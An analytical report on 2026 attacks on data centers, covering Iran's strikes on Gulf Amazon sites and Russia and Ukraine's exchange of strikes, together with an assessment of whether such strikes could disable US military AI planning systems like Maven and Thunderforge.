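The threat to the buildings is believable. Iran has already hit Amazon's sites, and it would have less to lose by escalating if the other side had resumed the war. The predicted economic collapse is much less believable. Johnson cites the point that Iran's March strikes hit only three of the region's roughly 233 data centers, but disputes its importance. Most American data centers are in the United States, out of reach of Iran's drones. A successful attack on Stargate UAE would cost investors billions of dollars and might shake confidence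 in AI companies, but the damage would be far smaller than a depression.

It is hard to tell whether the threats have deterred anyone. The ceasefire that the United States and Iran agreed to in June soon broke down. By early July, American forces were striking Iran again in retaliation for attacks on merchant ships, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). The United States has since carried out occasional strikes that it calls limited or defensive. Ajker Patrika's *Iran Threatens Gulf Oil, Data and AI Infrastructure* relays a report that President Trump had backed away from a new attack seven times in four months.

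Trump had other reasons to hold back. Oil had risen above $113 a barrel by then, and he argued that a naval blockade was already putting enough pressure on Iran. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that the standoff continued on 4 December, with the Strait of Hormuz closed and the blockade in place. Trump said that day that new Israeli strikes on Iran would "make sense" once Israel had a new government. The danger to data centers may have contributed to his caution, but threats against oil and shipping could explain it on their own.

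### Military computing or economic pain?

Iran has given a military reason for its attacks. The Guards said they had targeted Bahrain because Amazon hosted American military work there. Amazon declined to comment. Rezaei later said that no arrangement could allow attacks on Iran's "economic lifelines" while protecting the infrastructure that made those attacks possible. He was claiming both that the data centers helped Iran's enemies fight and that Iran was entitled to damage their economies in return.

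Some observers accept part of the military argument. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), published by an American think tank critical of military intervention, argues that the United States made Gulf data centers dual use by having them serve its own military as well as civilians. Mehr goes further and claims that a data center loses its civilian immunity once its computing also serves military purposes, but the legal test is stricter.

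UNIDIR wrote in April that no public information established whether the data centers Iran hit were directly contributing to military operations. American forces used AI in the war, but that does not show that they ran it on Amazon's computers in the Gulf. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told the news site DefenseScoop that the government keeps its sensitive work in facilities within the United States, though he accepted that the strikes may have affected "contractor and non-operational data". If he is right, Iran may have hit some data connected with the American military without weakening its operations much.

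Iran's choice of targets also doesn't fit the military explanation well. The Guards gave that explanation for Bahrain, where the drone landed near a data center in March, but the two direct hits that month were in the UAE. In the same campaign, Iran attacked refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions in neighboring countries, and CNN described its strategy as countering military might with economic pain. The known victims of the Amazon outages were banks, payment companies and delivery services.

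The threats since then are clearer evidence that Iran's aim is punishment. Attacking an unfinished data center could not deny American forces a service they were using. It could stop them from using the site later, but Rezaei spoke about the American economy and the investments of American families. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute in Washington told Reuters that Tehran wanted Gulf governments and company executives to press Trump about the risk to their investments. If so, the threat can work even if the American military has no computers in the Gulf.

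Statements from October and November are weaker evidence of what Iran's planners wanted in March, because officials may have noticed the economic alarm that the first strikes caused and built a strategy around it afterwards. The planners may also have sincerely believed that Amazon's sites served American forces, since the Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon and Amazon would not discuss the matter. Some of the first hits may even have been accidental. Johnson calls the March strikes "incidental", whereas UNIDIR calls them deliberate. Direct hits on two separate Amazon facilities make an accident unlikely, and the Guards later claimed to have aimed at the company, though a government may also claim that an accidental hit was planned.

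On the available evidence, Iran's main aim was probably punishment, though its military explanation may have been partly sincere. The strikes did some economic harm. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that insuring data centers in the Gulf has become more expensive, and that neither Amazon nor its competitors in the region can reasonably promise customers that the disruptions will not recur. The strikes have not been shown to have deprived American forces of computing. Any military customer in Bahrain had weeks of warning between the March and April failures, as did the banks and delivery companies that moved their work elsewhere.

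## Russia and Ukraine attack each other's data centers, 2026

Iran hit several data centers in the Gulf and lost one at home, but that war was mostly about other things. Russia and Ukraine went further in autumn 2026, the fifth year of Russia's full-scale invasion, when each set out to destroy the other's data centers. Ukraine called its strikes retaliation for Russia's, so the exchange is the best evidence so far on retaliation in kind, in which a state responds to an attack by hitting the same sort of target.

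The American war with Iran had drained stocks of the Patriot interceptors that Ukraine uses against ballistic missiles, according to *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Russia took advantage of the shortage to step up its attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure as winter approached.

### Russia's campaign from September

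The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says Russia's campaign against data centers and telecommunications sites began in mid-September. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) reports the institute's view that the Kremlin was seeking "alternative defeat mechanisms" after battlefield setbacks. The institute thought Russia wanted to weaken Ukraine's economy.

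On 23 September, a Russian attack damaged a Kyiv data center that held network equipment for the internet provider UTELS. The attack disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households and affected the cloud service Fex.net, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes*. The web hosting company MiroHost lost its Kyiv data center the same day, but its reserve capacity abroad protected most of its clients.

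Russia struck Kyiv again on 25 September, hitting an office building that housed a data center belonging to the telecommunications company Datagroup. The company said its services kept running from backup sites. The next day, an attack on another office building in the city forced a Cosmonova data center to shut down and interrupted broadcasts by several television channels. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes both attacks. Many of these data centers were in ordinary city buildings, so the strikes also endangered people nearby. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that the 25 September attack on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district killed at least three people and injured seven, including a child.

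In September, Russia also struck the Kyiv data centers De Novo, New-Telco and United DC, the Parkovy telecommunications center, and sites of Omega Telecom and the phone company Vodafone, according to CNews. It struck a UkrSibbank data center in early October. Russia's Defense Ministry claimed that the Ukrainian armed forces or intelligence services used nearly all these sites. But the phrase "mandatory digital detox", which Meduza attributes to the Russian side, fits an attack on ordinary internet users better than one on military communications.

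### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VK

Between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six large data centers run by Yandex, often called Russia's Google. Yandex provides search, maps, email, taxis and payments, and rents cloud computing to more than 50,000 businesses. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, writes that Ukraine had already been attacking infrastructure that matters to large Russian businesses, but not their data centers. Ukraine then struck sites belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and VK, the company behind the social network VKontakte.

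The table lists the dates, the AI compute at each site and the first reports of damage. The supercomputer capacities come from TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* and are peak speeds in petaflops (quadrillions of calculations per second).

| Date in October | Site | AI compute | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Chervonenkis (29.42 petaflops) and Lyapunov (20.03) | Operations stopped completely |
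| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | None of Yandex's three supercomputers | Several modules destroyed |
| 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Galushkin (20.64 petaflops) | Whole site offline |
| 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | AI center under construction | Sberbank confirmed a hit |
| 18 | VK, St Petersburg | Not reported | Failures in VK's services |

Yandex had practiced for an accident that disabled one of its six data centers, as ABC News reports, but not for the loss of three in four days. Amazon's customers in the UAE had faced the same problem in March, when two availability zones failed together.

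In November, Yandex's cloud division announced that it could not recover 2.84 percent of the customer data affected by the attacks and had restored the rest. It blamed the loss on critical damage to equipment and a lack of backups. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Yandex is the only source for the figure and has not said how many customers lost data or which sites had held it. The figure covers only stored files, not how much computing capacity survived.

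Yandex now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines, the rented computers in its cloud, though customers can switch them off. It has also opened another availability zone at a separate, undisclosed location, which offers fewer services for now.

### Counting the attacks

Sources disagree on how many Russian data centers Ukraine hit. ABC News lists the five in the table, and TechRadar says "about five". LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, says Yandex, VK and Sberbank own 12 large data centers and Ukraine struck six of them in October, but it names only five regions. It may have counted separate attacks on the same site, or included a strike that the others left out.

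The number of Russian data centers that Ukraine hit is even less certain, because some targets were telecommunications offices with server rooms, and two companies that reported damage may have rented space in the same building. About a dozen names appear in public reports between mid-September and 19 October.

In October, NBC News counted 27 attacks on data centers worldwide in 2026. Five in Russia, about a dozen in Ukraine, and five or six in the Gulf and Iran add up to 22 or 23, so NBC's figure is plausible if it includes less publicized incidents or repeated attacks. By either total, Russia and Ukraine accounted for most of the attacks, although Iran had started six months earlier. Comparing such totals tells us little unless the people counting agree on what a data center is and whether an attack must damage it to be counted.

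### Why Russia had more to lose

*Data centre warfare* (2026), by researchers at the Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL) led by Vili Lehdonvirta, argues that Russia is probably more vulnerable than Ukraine to attacks on data centers. In the first months of the 2022 invasion, the Ukrainian government moved its core systems to American cloud companies in an emergency operation, and the country's largest bank reportedly did the same. A missile that hits a data center in Kyiv can no longer destroy the only copy of the data in those systems.

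Russia's computing is concentrated at home because its laws require companies to store Russians' personal data there and Western sanctions have made foreign services hard to use. This gave Yandex and a few other firms a captive market. Hosting services in Russia protected them from being switched off by foreign governments but left them within range of Ukrainian drones. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia lacks enough air defenses to cover such a large country.

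Russia has about 4.2 gigawatts of data center capacity, according to its national grid operator, but a large share of it consists of cryptocurrency mining machines that cannot run a bank or a government database. The Kyiv Independent, citing the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that customers already use nearly 90 percent of Russia's available cloud resources. Kommersant also estimates that replacing the damaged equipment will take about six months, and DIESL notes that some capacity may never return.

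Yandex moved some work to three Russian competitors, including VK's cloud business. On 18 October, Ukrainian drones hit VK's data center in St Petersburg. It is unclear whether the site was running any of Yandex's work, but the attack shows that backup capacity at another company is of limited use if Ukraine can strike it too. Russian companies have since looked for data center space in Kazakhstan, some to move their services there and others only to keep a backup. Russian data laws presumably limit how much they can send.

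DIESL found that only about 5 percent of the Russian public-sector internet domains in its sample depend directly on Yandex for email or for delivering web pages, though some agencies may depend on it through an intermediary. Much of the Russian state may therefore run on computers that Ukraine has not attacked, but DIESL doesn't know where those computers are or how far Russia relies on Chinese cloud companies. DIESL also found that Ukraine still depends on network connections to its data abroad, and many of the sites Russia hit belonged to internet and telecommunications companies. DIESL adds that Ukrainians need those connections to work from home under bombardment, to earn money from foreign clients and, reportedly, for some tactical military communications.

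### What the strikes did to Russia

There is strong evidence that Ukraine's strikes disrupted civilian life. The evidence is weaker for commentators' claims that the strikes also set back Russian AI research and weakened Russia's military AI.

People across Russia had trouble with banking, online shopping, navigation, taxis and Yandex's virtual assistant, Alisa. Courts that handle business disputes reportedly canceled or postponed hearings. DIESL also lists airport websites, glucose monitors and a state volunteering platform that was still showing an error page on 16 October. Taxi and food delivery apps also failed in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, and users reported similar problems in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia. Governments in the region have some reason for concern, since roughly 11 percent of public-sector domains in Tajikistan and 7 percent in Kazakhstan appeared to use Yandex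 for email in 2025.

These reports, from several countries and Yandex itself, agree on the main facts. Some of the longer lists are less reliable. LB.ua's list includes complaints about mobile companies, large banks and the government's online services portal, but a complaint shows only that a user had a problem, which might have been caused by an ordinary fault or Russia's own internet restrictions.

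The setback to AI research is plausible, but its size is unknown. The three machines were all of Yandex's supercomputers. They had a combined peak capacity of about 70 petaflops and used Nvidia A100 chips, an American design that sanctions make hard for Russia to replace. Nvidia gives the A100's peak speed as 19.5 trillion calculations per second, so the three machines probably contained fewer than 4,000 chips. That is tiny by American standards, since the largest American clusters contain hundreds of thousands of chips newer than the A100, which dates from 2020.

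Public reports place the supercomputers at Sasovo and Vladimir, and Yandex said both sites had stopped working. That does not prove the chips burned, and Yandex, Sberbank and VK have given few details. If most of the chips survived, Yandex could move them to another building and resume work within months. If most were destroyed, it would have to buy replacements through other countries, which LB.ua says takes longer and costs several times as much.

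Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". Connor Martin, whose analysis Mint summarized, considers the long-term effect uncertain. Martin's caution seems right, partly because Russian AI was already in difficulty. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that before October the industry was struggling to get enough chips and electricity and had lost skilled engineers. If a Russian model falls further behind in 2027, analysts will find it hard to say how much the drones contributed.

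Ukraine's aim is also uncertain. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) presents the mid-October strike as an attack on Russian AI, and Sberbank's center at Balakovo was unfinished, so Ukraine could hardly have targeted it to disrupt existing services. But Ukraine described the wider campaign as retaliation, and only a day after Sasovo it hit Yandex's Kaluga site, which housed none of the supercomputers. Yandex describes Kaluga as its largest computing facility, which made it an obvious target for causing disruption. Ukraine may have seen damage to AI as an added benefit.

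The claim about military AI is the weakest of the three. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology at two American research institutes, gives the best argument for it in The Kyiv Independent. Russia's military AI programs have traditionally worked separately from commercial developers, but they depend on some of the same computing resources, advanced chips and civilian specialists. Russia also recently announced plans to share data from drone attacks with developers to train neural networks. Fewer chips in the country would mean more competition for them.

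Bendett explains how harm could happen, but nobody has yet shown that it has. A decree that President Putin signed on 2 November lets the authorities requisition a tenth of private data centers' capacity, so civilian companies may have to absorb much of the shortage. The armed forces might even gain in the short run if engineers whose machines have stopped move to military projects. LB.ua claims more broadly that Russian data centers coordinate military supplies and process intelligence, and that their destruction has caused considerable chaos behind the front. It offers no evidence that the sites Ukraine hit did this work.

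Another disputed claim is that Russian bot networks, groups of automated accounts that spread propaganda, became less active after the strikes. The claim comes from CAT-UA, a group of Ukrainian analysts that, according to LB.ua, recorded a decline in coordinated messages against mobilization and in calls for President Zelensky to resign. The timing suggests a link, but the operators might have changed their campaign for other reasons, or a social media company might have removed their accounts. Bots also need far less computing than an AI supercomputer provides and can run on rented servers abroad, so any decline caused by the strikes would probably not last long. Ukrainian analysts also have an interest in showing that the attacks worked. Only an independent measurement covering the months before and after October could settle the question.

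### Did retaliation stop the attacks?

Russia continued its attacks after Ukraine retaliated. On the night of 19 October, the day after the VK strike, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed the equipment and infrastructure at a Datagroup data center. The company said it could not restore operations there, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). On 22 November, Russia's Defense Ministry claimed a drone strike on the server rooms of another company, MKM Telecom. *Russia Hits Oil Refining Facilities Deep Inside Ukraine With Geran Drones* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, lists the strike alongside attacks on a refinery, two electrical substations and a locomotive.

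The ministry's claim to have hit a data center in Dnipro on 2 December is uncertain. In his morning report, the regional governor mentioned a damaged office building, where a fire had begun the evening before, but no data center. Russian war correspondent Alexander Kots suggested that this was the building the ministry meant. The Russian news site 7info, which reported his comments, noted that nobody had independently confirmed it.

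Ukraine seems to have stopped attacking data centers after 18 October, or at least to have focused on them much less. The Kyiv Independent's November article lists no later strike. In late November, Ukrainian drones hit an oil refinery in Samara, a gas-fired power plant in southern Russia and an oil pumping station about 1,000 kilometers from the front, according to RMF24's *Ukraińcy trafiają tysiąc kilometrów od frontu. Kolejna ciężka noc dla Rosjan*.

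One reason for this may have been the price of oil. President Trump had objected to Ukraine's attacks on refineries because he blamed them for high fuel prices, and according to RMF24, Ukraine reportedly suspended them for two weeks in October at his request. Attacks on data centers did not raise fuel prices, so they may have been attractive during the pause. But the timing fits only in part, because Ukraine had begun to hit Yandex before the pause. When the pause ended in late October, Ukraine returned to targets that provide Russia with money and fuel for the war.

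DIESL's analysis implies that Russia should have wanted this exchange to end, since it had more to lose. Russia may have continued because it had already suffered most of the damage it feared, or because Ukraine's strikes seemed to have ended anyway. A threat to retaliate deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it will suffer further losses if it continues and be spared if it stops. Russia had little reason to believe it would be spared. Both countries had already been attacking each other's energy industries, and a Russian promise to leave Ukrainian servers alone might not have protected Russian ones.

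Russia responded to its losses mainly by trying to limit the damage from future attacks, and its officials began to consider underground data centers. This is reasonable for a government that expects the attacks to continue whatever it does.

The attacks on data centers also did not lead to a new kind of war. Russia hit them with the same missiles and drones it used against power stations, and Ukraine's strikes did not provoke an obviously different response. The two countries were already fighting a long war, and data centers became one more type of infrastructure target. This is only modestly reassuring about a crisis between nuclear powers that are still at peace, because a missile strike on a data center would then be the start of a war.

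## Whether a strike could disable an army's AI planning and simulation

Nobody has shown that any of the 2026 strikes stopped an army from planning or fighting. An attacker threatening to disable an enemy's AI planning would have to be able to hit the computers that the enemy's commanders use. The United States is the best case to study, because its officials and contractors have disclosed much about how they use military AI.

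### What Maven and Thunderforge do

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the main decision-support system of the American armed forces. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The fullest public description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

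Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data, documents and the positions of friendly forces on one map. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select a box, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, time and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Large language models answer questions about the data and suggest courses of action.

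CSIS quotes an assessment that, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. More than 100,000 personnel now use the system, up from about 20,000 in May 2025 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. Pentagon officials put the total at more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). If both figures are roughly right, about half of those strikes came on the first day, which would make sense if planners had prepared a target list before the war. Losing Maven that morning would not have erased such a list. Maven probably matters more on later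 days, when staff have to find missile launchers that keep moving. Neither figure shows how many targets officers would have found without it.

Thunderforge is a newer program for planning and wargaming. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, announced it in March 2025. The office chose Scale AI, the company Alexandr Wang ran when he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, to lead the work with Microsoft and the arms maker Anduril. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), the Pentagon wanted the software to summarize large amounts of information, draft plans and orders, and simulate alternative courses of action to compare their risks.

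The first users of Thunderforge were the commands responsible for the Pacific and Europe. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) describes preparations to use it in the Pacific command's annual exercise that June, the first time staff would use online AI tools there. Several AI agents, each acting as a digital staff officer, criticize a plan and run simulations of it. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an extract from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, includes a warning from the program's leader, Bryce Goodman, that a language model might produce a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. Officers therefore still have to check the system's plans, which helps keep their own planning skills in use.

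### Where the software runs

Since 2022 the Pentagon has bought much of its cloud computing through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Intercept reports that Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, Oracle runs Pentagon-only facilities in three places, and Amazon has similar regions at undisclosed locations. The Microsoft and Oracle sites are all inside the United States. Google offers networks with no connection to the public internet and small modular data centers that can be set up near a base.

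The Foreign Policy Research Institute points out that JWCC still relies on commercial power, so separate buildings do not make the military fully independent of civilian infrastructure. The Pentagon could not easily build its own cloud either because, in UNIDIR's view, commercial providers are the only organizations that can currently manage computing on the scale armed forces need.

The Pentagon has not published where Maven runs. CSIS says Maven operates on classified networks, and The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* mentions unclassified, secret and top-secret versions. *The NGA Maven Program* (2026), a brochure from the contractor Everforth ECS, advertises a "Maven Data Center" that once had more GPU capacity than Amazon's cloud for American government customers. But the brochure covers the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's image-analysis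 program, so it is weak evidence about the wider system.

After an attack, an ordinary data center with suitable chips could not simply take over Maven's work, because the government has to approve a building, its network and its staff before they handle classified data.

The software needs approval too, as the Pentagon found after a dispute with Anthropic over how the department could use Claude, the model that powered Maven's language functions. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily turn on other models. By late September OpenAI had replaced Anthropic in Maven, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). The change took up to six months, but the Pentagon probably kept using Claude for part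 of that time and had less reason to hurry than it would after an attack.

Data center capacity approved for classified work is growing. In June 2026 Amazon launched a cloud for contractors' classified work (Konkel 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). In July the cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos announced plans to run an AI cloud inside data centers that the government has approved for handling intelligence (Constantin 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Each new site gives the military another place to move its work, provided the site has spare chips and can run the same software.

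### One planning cycle, step by step

Suppose an American command in the Pacific has to plan the defense of a shipping route. The table lists the steps its staff would take, from the first reports to the final orders. Because the Pentagon does not say where each step runs, the third column shows where it could run, based on the size of the computation.

| Step | What AI can do | Computing needed | Without AI |
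|---|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Combine sensor feeds and reports on one map | Usually a distant data center and good network links | Staff call units and copy figures between systems |
| Find ships in images | Mark and count objects | Local hardware for nearby sensors, a data center for a whole ocean | Analysts examine a small part of the images |
| Analyze the mission | Summarize reports and list constraints | A data center for the largest models, a local server for smaller ones | Officers read the most important reports |
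| Draft plans | Propose several courses of action | A data center or a local server | Officers draft fewer alternatives |
| Simulate the plans | Play both sides many times | A data center for thousands of runs, a local server for a hundred | Staff play out a few cases on a map |
| Choose a plan | Compare advantages and risks | Very little | The commander decides |
| Write the orders | Draft orders for each unit | A local server | Officers write them |

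If staff lose the data center, they may struggle most with collecting data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. If the military has shut those systems down, staff cannot go back to them. According to the U.S. Army, Maven is also taking over tasks from older command-post software, and instructors are trying to train people as quickly as the system reaches them.

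Drafting plans and simulating battles are both inference, but simulation can need far more chips because the agents have to answer many questions in each imagined battle. In a hypothetical example, a staff simulates 100 battles of 20 moves each, with six agents answering at every move, for a total of 12,000 answers. If the model reads and writes a total of 2,000 words per answer, and a local server handles 4,000 words a second, the job takes 100 minutes. Simulating 10,000 battles would take the same server about a week, but 100 such servers in a data center could finish in 100 minutes.

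A staff that lost its data center could still simulate a plan, but it would test far fewer possibilities. Whether this matters depends on how much planners would learn from the extra simulations. Ten thousand simulations with the same mistaken assumption about the enemy may be no more useful than a hundred.

Some units already run AI on local computers. Vannevar Labs' *Deploying Agentic AI at Talisman Sabre 25* (2025), a defense company's account of its own product, describes running AI on a secure local server connected to a top-secret network. The company also used AI agents to simulate enemy behavior before the exercise. Chappell, in *Keeping defense operations connected*, notes that military personnel often work with unreliable communications and little bandwidth, which gives them a reason to run software locally even if nobody attacks a data center.

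Planning by hand is slow but familiar. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) says that staff officers spend hundreds of hours gathering the data for a major operation, and that older computer simulations and wargames with dice and maps also take a lot of labor. AI has not removed people from this work. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* reports that a March 2026 wargame testing a new AI tool lasted two weeks and had more than 150 participants.

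The gain from AI seems to vary widely between tasks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a claim that planning teams with AI agents completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, and that agents can build a simulation scenario in hours instead of weeks. These claims accompany an e-book by Scale AI, which sells the software, and the organization that ran the test is unnamed. If "36 percent faster" means 36 percent less time, an analysis that takes 6.4 hours with the software would take ten hours without it. Most commands could tolerate that delay. Waiting weeks for a new scenario would be much more serious, especially if the war had changed unexpectedly.

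### How many sites an attacker would have to destroy

A simple formula shows when destroying data centers would interrupt this work. The share of military demand that the surviving sites can serve is

min(1, *A* / *D*)

*A* is the surviving capacity that the government has approved for military work, and *D* is military demand. The share is never more than 1, because capacity beyond *D* adds nothing.

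In this invented example, a country has ten data centers with 10 units of capacity each, and its armed forces need 5 units.

| Case | Surviving approved capacity | Military demand | Share served |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten sites approved, three lost | 70 | 5 | 100% |
| Only two sites approved, one lost | 10 | 5 | 100% |
| Only two sites approved, both lost | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| Only two sites approved, one lost, demand tripled | 10 | 15 | 67% |

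If all ten sites are interchangeable, losing three would not interrupt the service, and one surviving site would have twice the capacity the military needs. If the government has approved only two, losing both ends the service, although 80 units of suitable capacity are still running elsewhere in the country. An attacker would then care much more about the number of approved sites than about the country's total compute.

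Demand also rises in war, when more people use the software and more sensors feed it. In the last row, the military could meet all its needs before the attack but only two-thirds of them afterwards. It might still do its most important work by postponing budget reports and routine summaries. If both approved sites were lost, a local server with 1 unit of capacity could meet a fifth of the original demand, and commanders could reserve it for the most important work.

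The formula assumes that surviving sites can share the work and that users can reach them. A site with spare chips is useless if it lacks the data, runs a different version of the software or has lost its network link. If all the sites share control software, a single fault could also reduce *A* to zero.

The United States has not made public how many sites are approved, how much spare capacity they have, how long it would take to approve another, or whether its commands have practiced moving Maven to another site during a large exercise. Without these facts, nobody outside the government can say whether the country is closer to the first row of the table or the third. The third row looks unlikely for American military computing as a whole, because four companies supply it from several regions, but a single program could still depend on one or two sites.

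### Deptula's warning and its critics

David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, argued in a May article that nearly every military function now depends on storing, moving and processing data quickly (reported in Ma, 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*). He expects victory to go to the side that can sense, decide and act faster, and concluded that "a shortfall in data storage and computing capacity could be catastrophic". He was urging Americans to accept more data centers, but his reasoning also applies to losing them in an attack.

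The best evidence for his view is the amount of work that people could no longer do by hand. Officials told Terrill that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading them all would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days. A targeting cell that has shrunk from 2,000 people to 20 could not return to its old size in a week, because the military would have to find and train the staff.

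During the dispute with Anthropic, Michael similarly wondered what would happen in the next fight "if this software went down". He was worried about a company's safety restrictions, but they could affect an officer in the middle of an operation much as a strike would.

The same figures can also support the view that a strike would not disable an army's AI planning. Nobody read most of those six million pages before Maven, and the armed forces still fought. Processing the text also takes little compute. At 500 words a page, nine servers like the one in the simulation example could process it once, though images, video and repeated questions would need many more. A military that can afford Maven can probably afford spare chips for its most urgent tasks, and a smaller model on a local server may be good enough to summarize reports.

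Past attacks on computing and communications also suggest that armies adapt. Iraq's government kept giving orders in 1991, and many of Amazon's customers in the Gulf soon recovered by moving their work abroad. Ukraine's move to the cloud included intelligence and targeting data, and let its operations continue with little disruption, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. But none of these cases involved an army that depended on language models.

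Human planners are a good backup only if they keep practicing. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) warns that users without enough training tend to let models replace their own critical thinking. After several years of using AI, a staff might plan worse without it than they did before adopting it. This risk grows with time, so evidence from 2026 may understate the later risk.

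Deptula's argument is also about relative speed. If both sides lose their AI planning, neither gains the advantage he describes. If only one side loses it, that side has a strong reason to attack the other's data centers in return. Both would then plan more slowly, and both would have used up weapons.

In most wars, losing AI planning for a few days would probably not be catastrophic. Catastrophe is more plausible at the start of a war against an equally capable enemy, when staff may have to find hundreds of moving targets before their own bases are hit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends that commands hold wargames in which data centers fail and exercises that test backup compute. The results would be better evidence than anything now available, but the military might well keep them secret.

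### Testing the threat to disable AI planning

A government might threaten to disable an enemy's AI planning as a step between ordinary fighting and attacks on cities or nuclear forces. Whether the enemy believes the threat depends on what the attack would achieve and what the attacker would lose by carrying it out. The table compares physical attacks with cyber disruption, using the United States as the target.

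| Test | Physical attack | Cyber disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | High only if few approved sites exist | High if it affects many sites at the right time |
| Feasibility | Missiles or drones must reach buildings on American territory | A weakness must still exist on the day of the attack |
| Speed of recovery | Years for the building, minutes to months for the service | Usually hours to weeks |
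| Reversibility | None | Often possible if the attacker does not erase data |
| Cost to the attacker | Open war with a nuclear power | Lower, but retaliation is still possible |

The military value of interrupting an army's AI depends heavily on timing. A two-day interruption might matter a great deal to a country beginning an invasion and hardly at all to one in the third year of a war. If the attacker needs only those two days, destroying the building adds little. Attacks on the supplies behind AI compute take even longer to have an effect. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how a country could hold back a rival's AI by restricting its chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers, using anything from drones to economic pressure. Most of these methods would weaken the AI a rival can build in future years but would not stop its military staff from planning next week's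 operations.

Sites in the American interior would be hard to attack physically, and few countries have weapons that could reach them. An attacker might also not know which buildings run the software, since the Pentagon and Amazon keep some locations secret. A cyberattack avoids the problem of distance but is also uncertain to work, because classified networks are separate from the public internet and a defender may repair a weakness without knowing that an enemy planned to use it.

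New systems may add weaknesses. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) says it could become one of the military's most attractive hacking targets. Putting many functions on one platform helps soldiers share information, but it also means the Army could lose more in a single failure. Army leaders told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the design, though only a determined opponent can fully test it.

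Recovery from a physical attack depends on the surviving approved capacity, as in the formula. After a cyberattack the chips are still there, but engineers have to find the fault and make sure the attacker no longer has access. In October 2025, an accidental fault at Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia caused more than 6.5 million reports of website outages, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, and Amazon restored most services within a day. Recovery from deliberate sabotage would probably take longer, because commanders might not trust the software even after it restarted. An officer who suspected someone had altered a map or a target list would have to check it by hand.

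A reversible attack helps a government coerce its enemy because the government can offer to restore service in return for concessions, which it could not do after burning down a data center. But reversible damage is easier to endure, so the enemy may prefer to wait for its engineers to repair it.

The strongest argument against physical strikes is the risk to the attacker. A foreign missile attack on a data center in the United States would be an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power, and American commanders might overcome the resulting slowdown within days. Leaders willing to take that risk would probably have more valuable targets, such as air bases and ports, so a threat to strike data centers only to disrupt AI planning isn't very believable. The threat is more believable against a country without nuclear weapons whose army relies on one or two sites, because the attacker risks less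 and can expect a longer interruption.

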